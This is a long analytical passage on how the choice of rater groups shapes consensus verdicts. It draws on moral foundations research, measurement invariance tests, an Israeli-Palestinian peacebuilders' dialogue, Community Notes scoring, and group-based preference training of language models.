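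The samples were self-selected and leaned left, with 902 liberals and 264 conservatives in the first. Some of the scales were also poor. The four statements about loyalty had a Cronbach's alpha of 0.24, so people who agreed with one were hardly more likely to agree with the others. This is not surprising, since one is about turning in a brother who committed murder and another is about whether a government should favour its own people. Graham and colleagues report that nearly all the individual items showed the expected pattern, but the averages give little information about how large the gap is on any particular verdict.

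### What a division by ideology would keep

If a verdict must hold among both liberals and conservatives, verdicts based on care and fairness would probably pass because both sides value them, while verdicts based on loyalty, authority and purity would probably fail because conservatives value them more. The model would then learn roughly the morality that Haidt and Graham attribute to liberals.

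The table supports this for only two of the four methods. A developer who kept the two foundations with the smallest gaps would keep care and fairness when using moral statements or money, loyalty and care when using relevance ratings, and loyalty and purity when using sermons. The developer would not keep fairness when using relevance ratings because liberals exceed conservatives on fairness by almost as much as conservatives exceed liberals on authority.

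The sermons are the weakest evidence of the four. For care, the raters read only words related to war and violence. Unitarian ministers mostly used "war" to mean the war in Iraq, while Baptist ministers never used it that way and tended to mean a war between heaven and hell.

The money results pose a different problem for the theory. On average, liberals wanted slightly more money than conservatives to harm someone, but the difference reversed after controlling for age, gender, education and religious attendance. Graham and colleagues suspect that conservatives are more reluctant to trade any moral rule for money, which would raise their scores on all five foundations. This is plausible, but they proposed it after seeing the result.

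A developer who looks for common ground between left and right by requiring a minimum level of support in every group is more likely to end up with the expected liberal-looking morality than one who requires equal support. People across the political spectrum rated care and fairness as very relevant, so these would pass a minimum even though liberals rated them higher. Liberals gave clearly lower ratings to the binding foundations, which would fail if the minimum were high enough. Requiring equal support, or strict invariance, can remove care and fairness too, because liberals and conservatives rated them differently.

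Graham and colleagues chose a single left-to-right scale because it is a useful approximation that predicts votes and opinions. Their money study also included 1,034 libertarians, who refused to break the taboos less often than either liberals or conservatives did on all five foundations. Liberals and conservatives nearly matched on care and fairness in that study, so treating libertarians as a separate group would make those two foundations harder to keep as points of agreement.

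Liberals and conservatives look more alike when researchers use other methods. Frimer, Biesanz and colleagues (2013), in *Liberals and Conservatives Rely on Common Moral Foundations When Making Moral Judgments About Influential People*, had 100 experts assess how 40 influential figures had affected each moral foundation, then had 177 liberal and conservative American professors rate the figures. Both groups relied on care, fairness and purity, but not on authority or loyalty. Blumenau and Lauderdale, in *Liberals and Conservatives Rely on Very Similar Sets of Foundations When Comparing Moral Violations*, asked people in the UK and the US to compare concrete violations, and found broadly similar intuitions on the left and right. Developers who train reward models also collect comparisons, so requiring verdicts to hold across ideological groups might remove less of their data than the questionnaire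 results suggest.

However, *Moral Disagreement across Politics is Explained by Different Assumptions* argues that liberals and conservatives can both judge by harm and still reach different verdicts, because they have different ideas about who is easily harmed. If so, both groups could accept care as a general principle but disagree on many verdicts based on it.

Judgments about the binding foundations may also vary more from person to person, regardless of politics, religion or race. In *Learning Moral Diversity*, Ren, Mitchell and Roughan (2026) analysed 35,108 tweets that 23 trained annotators had labelled by foundation. The annotators agreed less about authority, loyalty and purity than about care and fairness. When Ren and colleagues added a layer to their model that learned each annotator's habits, its F1 accuracy score rose by 16.6 points for purity and 14.0 for authority, compared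 with 7.7 for care and 5.2 for fairness. The labels record what a tweet expresses, not whether the annotator agrees with it. Even so, a developer who discards labels that depend on the annotator would lose more of them for purity and authority than for care and fairness.

Tests of chatbots don't show a clear political lean. *Mapping the Moral Foundations of Machines* (Oliver, Crawley and colleagues, 2026) found that six older models rated violations of fairness most wrong and violations of loyalty least wrong, though the loyalty scenarios may have been milder. *Investigating Political and Demographic Associations in Large Language Models* (Smith-Vaniz, Lyon and colleagues, 2025) tested models on the moral statements from 2009 and found no consistent bias towards liberal or conservative answers.

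### Whether the questions measure the same thing

A gap between two groups' scores is evidence of a moral difference only if the questions measure the same thing in both groups. Psychologists call this property measurement invariance. They usually assume that a person's answer to a question has three parts:

answer = τ + λ · η + error

Here η is the strength of the person's concern, which nobody can observe directly. The loading λ is how strongly the answer depends on that concern, and the intercept τ is the expected answer from someone for whom η is zero. Researchers then test three increasingly strict conditions.

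1. Configural invariance: the same questions belong to the same foundations in every group.
2. Metric invariance, also called weak invariance: the loadings are equal as well. Researchers can then compare relationships, such as how strongly purity goes with conservatism in each group.
3. Scalar invariance: the intercepts are equal too. Only then can researchers compare average scores.

Suppose a question about chastity has a loading of 1 among both Christians and atheists, but an intercept of 3 among Christians and 2 among atheists, perhaps because the word sounds religious. A Christian and an atheist with the same concern for purity, η = 1, will answer 4 and 3. A developer who compares the answers will see a one-point gap and may remove the verdict, even though the two people care equally about purity.

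If the loadings and intercepts are equal, then

E[answer | η, group 1] = E[answer | η, group 2].

Measurement invariance has the same form as Creager and colleagues' condition for an invariant model, but with a hidden concern in place of the observable features of a case. The groups can still differ in how strong the concern is, so measurement invariance doesn't imply that any verdict is invariant. It only lets researchers attribute differences in average scores to differences in concern.

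### Tests by country, race, gender and religion

In their first study, Graham and colleagues compared respondents from the United States (695), the United Kingdom (477) and all other countries (417). They concluded that the loadings were equal and that politics had the same effect on the foundations in all three groups. The loadings differed by an ordinary chi-square test (42.27 with 20 degrees of freedom, p ≈ 0.003), but such tests detect trivial differences in large samples, and the measure of misfit they also reported was close to zero. They compared nations, whereas the paper's main claim is about liberals and conservatives.

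Graham, Nosek and colleagues later presented the Moral Foundations Questionnaire in *Mapping the Moral Domain* (2011). About 95% of their participants came from Western industrialised democracies. Two psychologists at the University of Oregon then tested the questionnaire's 20-question short form on data from students in 27 countries on five continents, splitting the countries into three sets of nine.

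In all nine countries of the first set, the five-foundation model produced impossible results, with at least one correlation between foundations above 1. This usually means that the model has more factors than the data can support. The researchers pooled these countries and let the data show which questions belonged together. Only 10 of the 20 questions fitted best with their intended foundation. The revised model ran in six countries of the second set, with 1,906 students, and they tested it there for measurement invariance:

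| Condition | CFI (good above 0.95) | RMSEA (good below 0.06) |
|---|---|---|
| Configural | 0.870 | 0.065 |
| Metric | 0.819 | 0.072 |
| Scalar | 0.621 | 0.100 |

Both columns measure how well a model fits. The fit was mediocre even under the loosest condition and became much worse when the intercepts had to be equal. In the third set, the same model ran in only two of nine countries.

Some of this may be due to the study's methods. The students were paid, the questions always came in the same order, and a longer questionnaire or larger samples might have worked better. But two other questionnaires did better in the same survey, including one about general beliefs designed from the start by an international team. *The five-factor model of the moral foundations theory is stable across WEIRD and non-WEIRD cultures* reached a more favourable conclusion with the short form in 30 societies. (WEIRD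 stands for Western, educated, industrialized, rich and democratic.) The data supported five foundations, but the loadings differed between WEIRD and other cultures. Given the results of either study, comparing average scores between WEIRD and other cultures is therefore unsafe.

The results for race are more mixed. According to PsyPost, a team led by Don Davis and Kenneth Rice of Georgia State University found that the theory does not replicate well among Black people in the United States. They studied two samples, of 693 and 490 students, both more than half Black. The five-foundation model fitted poorly. When the team tested each foundation separately, the questions met the metric condition across Black and white students but failed the scalar one. Researchers can therefore compare how each foundation relates to politics in the two groups, but not the groups' average scores.

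Conservatism was more weakly related to authority and purity among Black students than among white ones, whether the researchers measured conservatism with one question or four. *Remapping the foundations of morality* (2021) cites a meta-analysis in which the correlations between politics and all five foundations were close to zero in Black samples. The racial mix of the raters therefore affects which verdicts a division by ideology removes. Suppose 70% of white conservatives and 30% of white liberals approve of a verdict about obedience, and 50% of Black raters approve whatever their politics. The gap between conservatives and liberals is 40 points if all the raters are white, 20 points if half of each political group is Black, and zero if all the raters are Black.

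Moral questionnaires can fail to work the same way even across men and women. In *Moral Foundations Questionnaire and Moral Foundations Sacredness Scale*, De Buck and Pauwels (2023) gave Dutch translations of both instruments to 1,496 students. The short questionnaire did not fit the five-foundation model and failed the metric condition across men and women, while the sacredness scale met that condition.

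In *Clarifying Measurement Issues With the Purity Subscale of the Moral Foundations Questionnaire*, Crone and Laham (2023) compared Christians and nonreligious people in four samples with a total of 8,005 participants, and traced the subscale's measurement problems to a single question. Problems can also appear within one group, before any comparison. In *Testing the Moral Foundations Questionnaire within a Muslim society*, Akhtar, Francis and colleagues (2023) gave the 30-question version to young adults in Pakistan, and their initial analyses did not show that answers to the questions within each foundation were consistent with one another.

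Saroglou, in *Religious moral righteousness over care*, combined 45 studies and found that religious people endorse loyalty, authority and purity more strongly than care. Dividing raters by religiosity might therefore have much the same effect as dividing them by ideology. But the two divisions may not separate raters equally on each foundation. In the money study, which held religious attendance constant, politics was much more weakly related to purity than to loyalty, perhaps because purity is tied more to religion than to politics.

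The results so far are as follows. A dash means that the source does not settle the matter.

| Division | Same five foundations | Equal loadings | Equal intercepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| US, UK and other countries, relevance ratings | assumed | yes | – |
| 27 countries, short form | no | no | no |
| WEIRD and other cultures, short form | yes | no | – |
| Black and white US students | no | yes, for each foundation separately | no |
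| Men and women, Dutch short form | no | no | – |

A questionnaire can thus pass on one axis and fail on another, at least at the level of loadings. But the rows also differ in language, sample and questionnaire version, which may partly explain the different results. A cleaner test would use one version and one large sample, divided by each axis in turn.

*Morality Beyond the WEIRD* (Atari, Haidt and colleagues, 2023) revised the questionnaire partly to make it work better across cultures. Its 36-question version splits fairness into equality and proportionality, the idea that people should get what they deserve. Graham and colleagues had warned that conservatives might care more than liberals about some kinds of fairness. An average of equality and proportionality could therefore hide two gaps in opposite directions, as in Verdict 3 of the invented example.

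*Decoding morality across cultures* (Kara-Yakoubian, 2024) reports that the revised questionnaire was reliable in a study of 3,902 people in 19 nations, and that purity varied most between cultures. Reliability within each nation doesn't establish that the intercepts are equal across nations. Atari and colleagues also checked comparability with alignment, a method that accepts some differences in loadings and intercepts and looks for the solution that keeps them small. This standard is more realistic for 19 nations than exact equality, but also more lenient. *Validation of the moral foundations questionnaire-2 (MFQ-2) in Germany* (Musa, Müller and Hopp, 2026) is a published plan to test a German version on about 1,200 people, including for measurement invariance.

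### Wording or moral difference

One reply to all these failures is that they come from badly worded questions, not from any moral difference between the groups. In *The Effect of Ideological Identification on the Endorsement of Moral Values*, Voelkel and Brandt give the example of a question that measures loyalty by asking whether it matters that someone showed love for their country. Conservatives may score higher because they feel more warmly about the country, not because they value loyalty more. If the question were about love for a labour union, liberals might score higher.

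An experiment could test this by keeping the value fixed, varying the group named in the question, and randomly assigning respondents to the versions. If the gap between liberals and conservatives reverses when the question names the union instead of the country, the gap came from the group named. If conservatives score higher with every group, including ones that liberals prefer, they probably value loyalty more.

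Another way is to check which questions cause the failure. A problem confined to one question, like the one Crone and Laham found, suggests a wording problem. Suppose two groups differ by 0.2 points on four questions about purity and by 2.2 points on a fifth. The average gap is (4 × 0.2 + 2.2) / 5 = 0.6, and it drops to 0.2 without the fifth question. If the gap is spread evenly over questions with very different wording, a moral difference is more likely. Agreement between methods helps for the same reason, because a badly phrased survey question can't explain why preachers choose certain words.

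Statistics cannot always distinguish a group that cares more from one that uses the top of every scale. If every question's intercept is higher in one group by an amount proportional to its loading, the answers look exactly as they would if that group had a stronger concern. The same doubt applies to the image ratings in DIVE, where women gave higher harm scores than men. The women may have seen more harm, or needed less harm to choose a high number. A developer could check this by adding a few reference images whose harm both groups describe in the same words, then comparing the groups' scores for those images. But choosing the images requires assuming that both groups see them alike.

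Better wording also doesn't always make a verdict hold across political groups. Suppose the experiment shows that liberals and conservatives value loyalty equally, but that one side feels it towards the country and the other towards the labor union. A general question about loyalty would then pass the test across political groups, but questions about whether it is wrong to burn the flag or to cross a picket line would still fail. Raters judge a chatbot's answers to specific questions like these, so the developer would still lose both verdicts.

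## Israeli and Palestinian peacebuilders, with sides named in advance or inferred from votes

People who mediate conflicts look for statements that every side will accept, so they must decide what the sides are. *Using Collective Dialogues and AI to Find Common Ground* (Konya, Thorburn and colleagues, 2025) describes online dialogues in which more than 100 Israeli and Palestinian peacebuilders wrote and voted on such statements from April to July 2024. The researchers ran the project with the Alliance for Middle East Peace (ALLMEP), a network of civil society peacebuilders. They looked for common ground both between sides that the organisers had named beforehand and across a line of disagreement that an algorithm inferred from the votes.

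### How the dialogues ran

The organisers named three sides: Israeli Jews, Palestinians from the West Bank and Gaza, and Palestinian citizens of Israel. Konya and colleagues explain that dividing people only into Israelis and Palestinians might have marginalised the third group, whose members may not fully identify with either side.

Each of the three sides first held its own dialogue, with about 100 people in total. Israeli Jews went first because of the imbalance of power, which meant starting without any sign of goodwill from the others. Participants listed their values, their hopes and their "red lines", meaning acts they would not commit or accept from the other side. Some red lines matched. Palestinians from the West Bank and Gaza would not accept calls for forced displacement, and Israeli Jews had separately said they would not talk about deporting Palestinians. About 120 people from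 all three sides then took part in a joint dialogue.

Every dialogue had the same four steps.

1. Participants answered open questions anonymously and voted on a sample of each other's answers. An algorithm predicted their votes on the rest.
2. The team selected the answers most likely to have support across the sides.
3. A language model condensed these into short statements, which native speakers and representatives of the sides reviewed.
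4. All participants voted on all the final statements, with no predicted votes.

The joint dialogue produced five demands to world leaders and five messages to people in the region. The table lists each set in the participants' order of priority.

| Statement (shortened) | Addressed to | Support on the least favourable side |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate ceasefire and release of all hostages | world leaders | 92% |
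| Recognise both sides' trauma | world leaders | 90% |
| International fund for a comprehensive solution | world leaders | 93% |
| Include civil society and NGOs in peace talks | world leaders | 94% |
| Global coalition to rebuild Gaza | world leaders | 93% |
| Condemn violence and promote human dignity | residents | 93% |
| Demand an end to occupation and settlement expansion | residents | 84% |
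| Press governments to end hostilities and negotiate | residents | 92% |
| Recognise both peoples' right to self-determination | residents | 96% |
| Regional coalition against violence and extremism | residents | 92% |

Konya and colleagues withheld the percentages for each side because someone could use them to stir up division. The table therefore doesn't show which side the 84% for the statement on occupation came from.

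Approval is also a poor measure of importance. When participants ranked the five demands, the ceasefire demand was the clear favourite, averaging 0.88 on a scale that gives 1 point for first place, 1/2 for second, 1/3 for third and so on. No other demand averaged more than 0.33. Yet when each demand is judged by its approval on the side that supported it least, three of the other four did better than the ceasefire demand.

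### Scoring by the least favourable side

Max-min agreement ranks a statement by its lowest approval rate in any named group. If a(s, G) is the share of group G that agrees with statement s, the score is

a_min(s) = the smallest a(s, G) among the named groups G.

The score measures agreement rather than invariance, as does a rule that sets a minimum level of support in every group. It also does not depend on how many people each side sends. Konya and colleagues wanted this second property because they expected unequal attendance and did not want to turn anyone away.

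As with invariance, splitting a group never makes the test easier to pass, and naming three sides instead of two could make it much harder. Suppose 90% of 60 Israeli Jews, 50% of 20 Palestinian citizens of Israel and 90% of 40 Palestinians from the territories approve of a statement. With three sides, the statement scores 50. Dividing people by citizenship would merge the first two groups and raise the score to 80. Dividing them into Jews and Palestinians would raise it to about 77. Under either two-way division, the statement looks like common ground, although half of the Palestinian citizens of Israel don't approve of it.

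The same can happen inside the three groups. Religious and secular Israeli Jews form one group, and people from the West Bank and Gaza form another. Naming more groups would expose such splits, but each new group could veto a statement. Konya and colleagues give this as their reason for adding a second method at the selection stage. With groups for age, gender, religiosity and so on, a statement that bridges the main conflict can drop out because one subgroup shows low support. That low figure may be an error, since the algorithm predicted many of the votes.

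### Scoring by an inferred line of disagreement

The second method comes from Community Notes, a feature of the social network X. Users write notes that correct misleading posts, other users rate the notes as helpful or not, and X displays the notes that people who usually disagree both find helpful. Wojcik, Hilgard and colleagues (2022), in *Birdwatch*, introduced the algorithm when the company was still called Twitter. In the peacebuilders' version, the predicted vote of person p on statement s is

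v̂(s, p) = μ + i_p + i_s + f_p · f_s.

The term μ is the general tendency to agree, and i_p is person p's own tendency to agree. The factors f_p and f_s are the positions of the person and the statement on a line. Their product is positive if both are on the same side of zero and negative if they are on opposite sides. The statement's intercept i_s is the remaining support that the line does not explain.

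Nobody tells the algorithm what the line means. It chooses all these numbers together to minimise

Σ (v − v̂)² + λ_i (i_p² + i_s² + μ²) + λ_f (f_p² + f_s²),

where v is the actual vote and the sum covers all observed votes. Wojcik and colleagues set λ_i to 0.15 and λ_f to 0.03. Because large intercepts cost five times as much as large factors, the algorithm explains as much as it can by people's positions, and a note gets a high intercept only if people at different positions rate it helpful. On Twitter, it had to reach 0.40.

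Konya and colleagues instead plotted each statement by its factor and intercept and selected those close to a factor of 0 and an intercept of 2. This favored statements with high general support and little slant.

### Three invented statements

Suppose two sides send equal numbers of voters, half of them religious and half secular. They vote on whether shops may open on holy days (A), whether a shared parliament should sit in side 1's capital (B), and whether to repair the road between the two sides (C).

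This simplified calculation omits the penalties, μ and i_p, counts agreement as 1 and disagreement as −1, and places each voter at +1 or −1 on the line. A statement's intercept is then midway between the average votes at the two ends, and its factor is half the gap between them. If the line separates the two sides, B's average vote is 0.90 on side 1 (95% approval) and 0.10 on side 2 (55%). Its intercept is 0.50 and its factor is 0.40, so its distance from the target (shorter is better) is √(0.40² + 1.50²) ≈ 1.55.

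| Statement | Side 1, religious | Side 1, secular | Side 2, religious | Side 2, secular | Max-min for the two sides | Distance if the line is nation | Distance if the line is religion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: shops | 40% | 100% | 40% | 100% | 70% | 1.60 | 1.71 |
| B: parliament | 95% | 95% | 55% | 55% | 55% | 1.55 | 1.50 |
| C: road | 68% | 68% | 68% | 68% | 68% | 1.64 | 1.64 |

Max-min agreement ranks statement B last, while the latent factor method ranks it first whichever dividing line it finds, because the intercept is an average and enthusiasm on side 1 offsets lukewarm support on side 2. The distance rule barely penalises the slant, which moves B from 1.50 to 1.55. Statement A has the highest max-min score because naming only the two sides hides the religious split. If the organisers had named all four cells, A's score would have been 40%, the lowest of the three.

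The latent factor method ranks A second or last depending on which line the algorithm picks. It picks the line that accounts for the most variation in votes, which in this simplified case is the one with the larger sum of squared factors. Nation contributes 0.40² = 0.16, through B, and religion contributes 0.60² = 0.36, through A, so the line is religion. If the ballot also includes a statement D, that side 2 must pay for all the war damage, with 90% approval on side 1 and 10% on side 2, its factor along the national line is 0.80. Nation's total then rises to 0.16 + 0.64 = 0.80, the line becomes nation, and A overtakes C, although nobody has changed their mind about shops or roads. Adding D therefore changes which other statements count as common ground, even though D itself has no chance of being selected.

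The line also depends on how many people from each side vote. If side 2 makes up only 10% of the voters, a gap between the sides explains less of the total variation. Nation's total is multiplied by 4 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.36, which reduces it to about 0.29, and the line switches back to religion even with D on the ballot. Approval of B is then 91% among both religious and secular voters, and its distance improves to 1.18, but its max-min score is still 55%. The latent factor method puts the intercept midway between the two ends however many people are at each, so it can protect a small side, but only when the line happens to separate that side from the other.

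### Whether the two methods disagreed in practice

Konya and colleagues do not say whether the two rankings of the peacebuilders' answers differed. They pooled the selections, so an answer went forward if either method picked it. Max-min agreement between the sides could select an answer that divided religious from secular participants, and the latent factor method could select one that a single subgroup disliked. The final vote used only the three named sides, so the published percentages are evidence of agreement across those sides but not of how the latent factor method would have ranked the final statements.

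### What the inferred line follows on X

Community Notes offers better evidence about the latent factor method because X publishes its ratings. Wojcik and colleagues tested the method with surveys of Twitter users who did not write or rate notes. Democrats found the notes it chose about three percentage points more helpful than notes chosen by other rules, and Republicans found them about ten points more helpful. The algorithm had no data on party, yet in that American pool the division it inferred from ratings led it to choose notes with wider political appeal.

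Before the final scoring, however, the procedure removed raters whose early ratings had matched the provisional result less than 66% of the time, along with some people who wrote poorly rated notes. These filters removed roughly half of the raters. They were meant to keep out careless and malicious users, but they can also remove people who sincerely and persistently disagree.

Bouchaud and Ramaciotti (2025), in *Community Notes undermoderate polarizing content by design creating risks in electoral processes*, compared the line along which the platform divides raters with independent measures of ideology in 13 countries and found that it matches the left-right divide. If a false claim matters a lot to one camp, that camp may rate even an accurate correction as unhelpful, and X won't display it.

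Wojcik and colleagues used a single line because they had little data and a second one hardly improved the predictions. Andreou and Sirivianos (2026) had far more data and found in *Two Fault Lines* that a second line does help. On ratings the model had not seen, the typical error was 0.377 with no line, 0.309 with one, 0.290 with two and 0.289 with three. They interpret the first line as left against right and the second as trust in institutions, but did not measure either directly. Notes about immigration and elections divide raters almost entirely along the first line, while notes about Israel and Gaza divide them about equally along both. A single line therefore describes disagreement poorly on the subject the peacebuilders were discussing.

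Among notes with at least 100 ratings that barely divided raters along the first line, X displayed 71.5% of those that divided raters least along the second line, but only 11.7% of those that divided them most. The most divisive notes have low intercepts whether the model fits one line or two, so the gap isn't simply a result of fitting only one. Andreou and Sirivianos leave open whether X should display these notes. Requiring agreement across both lines would be stricter than the present rule, and requiring it across either would be more lenient. Someone therefore has to decide how many kinds of disagreement count, even when the lines are inferred.

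The most active 10% of raters cast 61.5% of the ratings. Andreou and Sirivianos warn that these raters may determine how the lines are drawn for everyone.

### Inferring the groups and still taking the minimum

A developer can also infer the sides by grouping participants by their votes, without using intercepts. Polis, an online consultation tool described in *Bridging Systems* (Ovadya and Thorburn, 2023), compresses the votes into two dimensions and sorts people into two to five clusters, using a statistic of fit to choose the number. *A Contextual Measure of Ambiguity in Prescriptive Text* (2026) takes two such groups and scores each statement by the lower of their approval rates, which is max-min agreement with inferred groups. This removes the averaging that put statement B first, but the groups still depend on who votes and which statements they vote on, much as the groups in environment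 inference depend on a reference model's errors.

Ovadya and Thorburn list as an open problem how to tell divides that matter from harmless ones, such as the one between librarians and people who like fishing. Votes can show that two clusters exist, but not whether a statement should need support from both. They also note that people on the left and right may share a prejudice against a disadvantaged minority, which would look like common ground. Max-min agreement has the same weakness unless the minority is one of the named groups.

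Both methods may also favour statements too bland to be useful. Konya and colleagues think wide agreement is easier to find on abstract statements than on concrete ones, and their list does include promoting human dignity. *A Contextual Measure of Ambiguity in Prescriptive Text* found no significant link between a statement's ambiguity and how well it bridged the two groups in any of four Polis datasets. This is only partly reassuring, because a clear statement can still commit nobody to anything.

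### Who could vote

The organisers restricted the pool to peacebuilders before anyone divided the participants into groups. They did so because ALLMEP wanted joint demands it could take to governments and messages its member organisations could use. ALLMEP's *Research, Surveys & Polls* describes the participants as members of ALLMEP's own community and mentions plans to extend the dialogues to the general public, among whom trust between Israelis and Palestinians was reaching record lows. Konya and colleagues stress that the participants had selected themselves and that the results do not represent either population. ALLMEP's *AI PULSE Phase I summary* (2024) reports a consensus among peacebuilders from all three groups, not among Israelis and Palestinians in general.

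Neither scoring method can correct for this, because Israelis and Palestinians who reject negotiation did not take part. Their votes could not lower a side's approval rate, and the line inferred from votes could not reflect a divide between them and the peacebuilders. The participants on all three sides also came from civil society, and they stood to gain from the demand to world leaders with the highest max-min score, which was to include civil society and NGOs in peace talks. They may well be right that such groups belong there, but this shared interest makes their agreement across national lines weak evidence for it.

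## Language models trained on feedback from chosen groups

The choice of groups affected which statements from the peacebuilding dialogues went to world leaders, and it also affects how a model behaves when developers divide its training data into groups. Since 2020, some researchers have divided the training examples instead of the people who judged them. Others have divided the people but given each group its own model or answers, rather than requiring one verdict to hold for everyone.

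### Dividing the examples instead of the raters

Zheng, Shen and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Generalization of Alignment with Human Preferences through Group Invariant Learning*, added an invariance penalty to reinforcement learning from human feedback. They believed they were the first to bring group invariance into reinforcement learning at all. Their worry was that a chatbot in training collects easy rewards and neglects hard prompts, so they wanted it to earn the same average reward in every group of training examples. In simplified form, with R₁ and R₂ as the average rewards in two groups, the rule is

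maximise (average reward) − β · Var(R₁, R₂).

The number β sets the weight of the penalty. Suppose the groups are equally large and a chatbot scores 0.9 in one and 0.5 in the other. The average is 0.7 and the variance is 0.04, so with β = 5 the total is 0.7 − 0.2 = 0.5. A chatbot that scores 0.6 in both groups has no variance and a total of 0.6. The second chatbot ranks higher under the rule, although it scores 0.3 lower on the easy examples and only 0.1 higher on the hard ones.

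A classifier infers the groups without group labels. It gives each of the chatbot's responses a probability of belonging to one of two groups, and learns to maximise the variance between them. The classifier and the chatbot take turns training, with the chatbot learning to reduce that variance. EIIL, which infers groups in the coloured-digit experiments, also searches for the worst violation of invariance, but it forms its groups only once, from a fixed reference model.

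This produced an easy group, where rewards rose quickly but fluctuated, and a hard group, where they rose slowly and steadily. Zheng and colleagues report that training was more stable and the models generalised better than with the standard method, both for a general assistant and for summarising text.

The classifier forms these groups by sorting answers after the raters' choices have been combined into a single reward model. The groups have nothing to do with nationality or religion, and no way of sorting the answers can recover which raters disagreed. The reward model can also give prejudiced answers the same high reward in both groups, in which case the penalty does nothing to correct the prejudice.

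Later methods more often divide people into groups. Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026) describe several in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*. Ramesh and colleagues (2024) tell the model which group a user belongs to and give extra weight to the group with the largest training loss. Zhao and colleagues (2024) predict a new group's preferences from a few examples, and Latham and Moharrami (2026) set minimum levels of welfare for protected groups. All three methods start from groups that somebody has already named.

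In *Fairness and Robustness in Invariant Learning*, Adragna, Creager and colleagues (2020) applied invariant risk minimization to judgments about toxic language in comments on online news articles. Annotators labelled about 28% of the comments about Black people as toxic, compared with about 11% of all comments, so an ordinary classifier might learn to treat any mention of Black people as a sign of toxicity.

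The environments were sets of comments, not groups of annotators. In every set, half the comments were toxic and half were about Black people. The researchers chose the comments so that 80% of those about Black people were toxic in one training environment, 90% in the other, and only 10% in the test environment. These rates are the same as in the coloured digits experiment, with identity in place of colour. The researchers then repeated the experiment for three other identities. The accuracies, in percent, were as follows.

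| Comments about | Ordinary training, familiar conditions | IRM, familiar conditions | Ordinary training, reversed test | IRM, reversed test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black people | 85.3 | 80.6 | 48.2 | 58.1 |
| Muslims | 84.7 | 81.1 | 48.6 | 57.0 |
| LGBTQ people | 84.4 | 78.7 | 55.7 | 60.5 |
| Neurodiverse people | 83.0 | 80.3 | 63.0 | 62.5 |

IRM improved accuracy on the reversed test by 5 to 10 points for three of the identities and not at all for the fourth. It also made the classifier's errors more even, reducing the average gap in error rates between comments about Black people and other comments from 49.6 to 29.8 points. But Adragna and colleagues estimate that a model that fully ignored identity could reach about 80% accuracy, so IRM missed most of the possible gain.

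The IRM model turned out to rely on comment length. Length predicted toxicity about equally well in both training environments, so it passed the invariance test, even though length doesn't make a comment toxic. The two environments were designed to differ in how identity related to toxicity, so the method could detect that identity was an unstable predictor but had no basis for dropping length.

Adragna and colleagues also cite evidence that annotators are biased against some of these groups when they label toxicity. The test set uses the same kind of labels as the training sets, so higher accuracy means closer agreement with annotators who may share that bias. The researchers would have had to divide the annotators into groups to expose it. They had a good reason to treat identity as irrelevant, since mentioning Muslims does not make a comment toxic, but they made that moral judgment before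 building the environments.

### Separate models for separate groups

Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025) divided their raters into groups in *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment*. They recruited 1,095 people in the United States and Germany. Each participant rated five chatbot answers on five qualities, including toxicity and emotional awareness, for a total of 27,375 ratings. The chatbot had no safety filters, and all the prompts concerned gender. To get varied answers, the researchers instructed the chatbot to reply as, for instance, an empathetic person or someone who believes in patriarchy.

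Ali and colleagues write that men rated the answers 18% less toxic than women did, but this figure is an odds ratio. With other attributes held constant, men had 18% lower odds of giving a higher toxicity rating, and their average rating was not necessarily 18% lower. The odds of a higher rating for emotional awareness were 27% higher for conservatives than for liberals, and 44% higher for Black participants than for white ones. Country made no significant difference to ratings of any of the five qualities. A developer who compared only American and German averages might conclude that the raters agreed, and miss the difference between men and women on toxicity.

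The researchers then trained separate models on feedback from women and men, liberals and conservatives, and white and Black participants, with the same number of ratings from each group. They used direct preference optimization, which adjusts a model towards the answers that raters scored higher without building a separate reward model. They repeated the training with seven base models and had GPT-4o-mini score the results for toxicity and emotional awareness on scales from 0 to 1.

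Models trained on women's feedback scored 0.035 lower on toxicity than models trained on men's. On emotional awareness, models trained on liberal feedback scored 0.049 higher than those trained on conservative feedback, and models trained on white participants' feedback scored 0.046 higher than those trained on Black participants'. These differences are statistically significant but modest. Changing the rating scale had an effect of similar size. Training reduced toxicity by 0.242 with five-point ratings and by 0.198 when the researchers converted the same ratings to yes or no.

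Conservative and Black participants had given the answers higher marks for emotional awareness, yet the models trained on their feedback scored lower on it. Perhaps people who give high marks to most answers provide less information about which answers are better. GPT-4o-mini's scores may also be closer to the judgments of liberal and white raters. In that case, a model that had learned exactly what Black participants regard as emotionally aware would get a low score for doing so. Two human experts checked 50 responses and agreed with GPT-4o-mini about 85% of the time, but this shows only that the experts judged in much the same way. Although the experiment is good evidence that the choice of raters changes the model, it doesn't reliably show which of the resulting models is better.

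Raters within each group also often disagreed. Krippendorff's alpha for toxicity was only between 0.33 and 0.44 in all six groups. A model trained on conservative feedback therefore reflects an average of differing conservative judgments.

### Keeping only what every rater agreed on

Ali and colleagues also compared five ways of handling disagreement without dividing the raters by identity. One was consensus filtering, which keeps an answer only if everyone who rated it gave it the same rating. This treats each rater as a separate group. The table shows how much each method changed toxicity compared with the untrained models. Ali and colleagues don't report how many labels each method left, so the label counts are estimates from their other figures.

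| Ratings used in training | Labels (estimated) | Change in toxicity |
|---|---|---|
| All ratings | 5,475 | −0.242 |
| Average rating of each answer | 1,761 | −0.229 |
| Majority rating of each answer | 1,761 | −0.158 |
| One rater's rating of each answer | 1,761 | −0.146 |
| Only answers with full consensus | about 260 | −0.039 |

Ali and colleagues conclude that disagreement carries useful information and that consensus filtering discards it. The results for the three methods in the middle rows support the first conclusion. These methods use the same answers and one label per answer, so the number of labels can't explain why averaging did so much better than majority voting. Averaging also did nearly as well as keeping every rating, with about a third as many labels.

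The last row is harder to interpret. Raters disagreed about roughly 85% of the 1,761 answers, so the filter left only about 260. Direct preference optimization learns from contrasts between better and worse answers, and few such contrasts may have remained. The researchers did not train a model on an equally small set of answers chosen at random. If such a model reduced toxicity by about 0.04, the size of the dataset would explain the poor result, while a reduction of about 0.2 would mean the filter itself was the cause. Without that comparison, the gap between 0.242 and 0.039 doesn't show that verdicts with full consensus are worse training data.

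The filter was also stricter than a developer would probably want. On a five-point scale, it counted two raters as disagreeing if one agreed that an answer was toxic and the other strongly agreed, so it discarded some answers whose raters were on the same side. But consensus among three people is only weak evidence of consensus among the public. If 80% of the public would call an answer toxic, three random people asked for a yes or no will all give the same answer 52% of the time (0.8³ + 0.2³).

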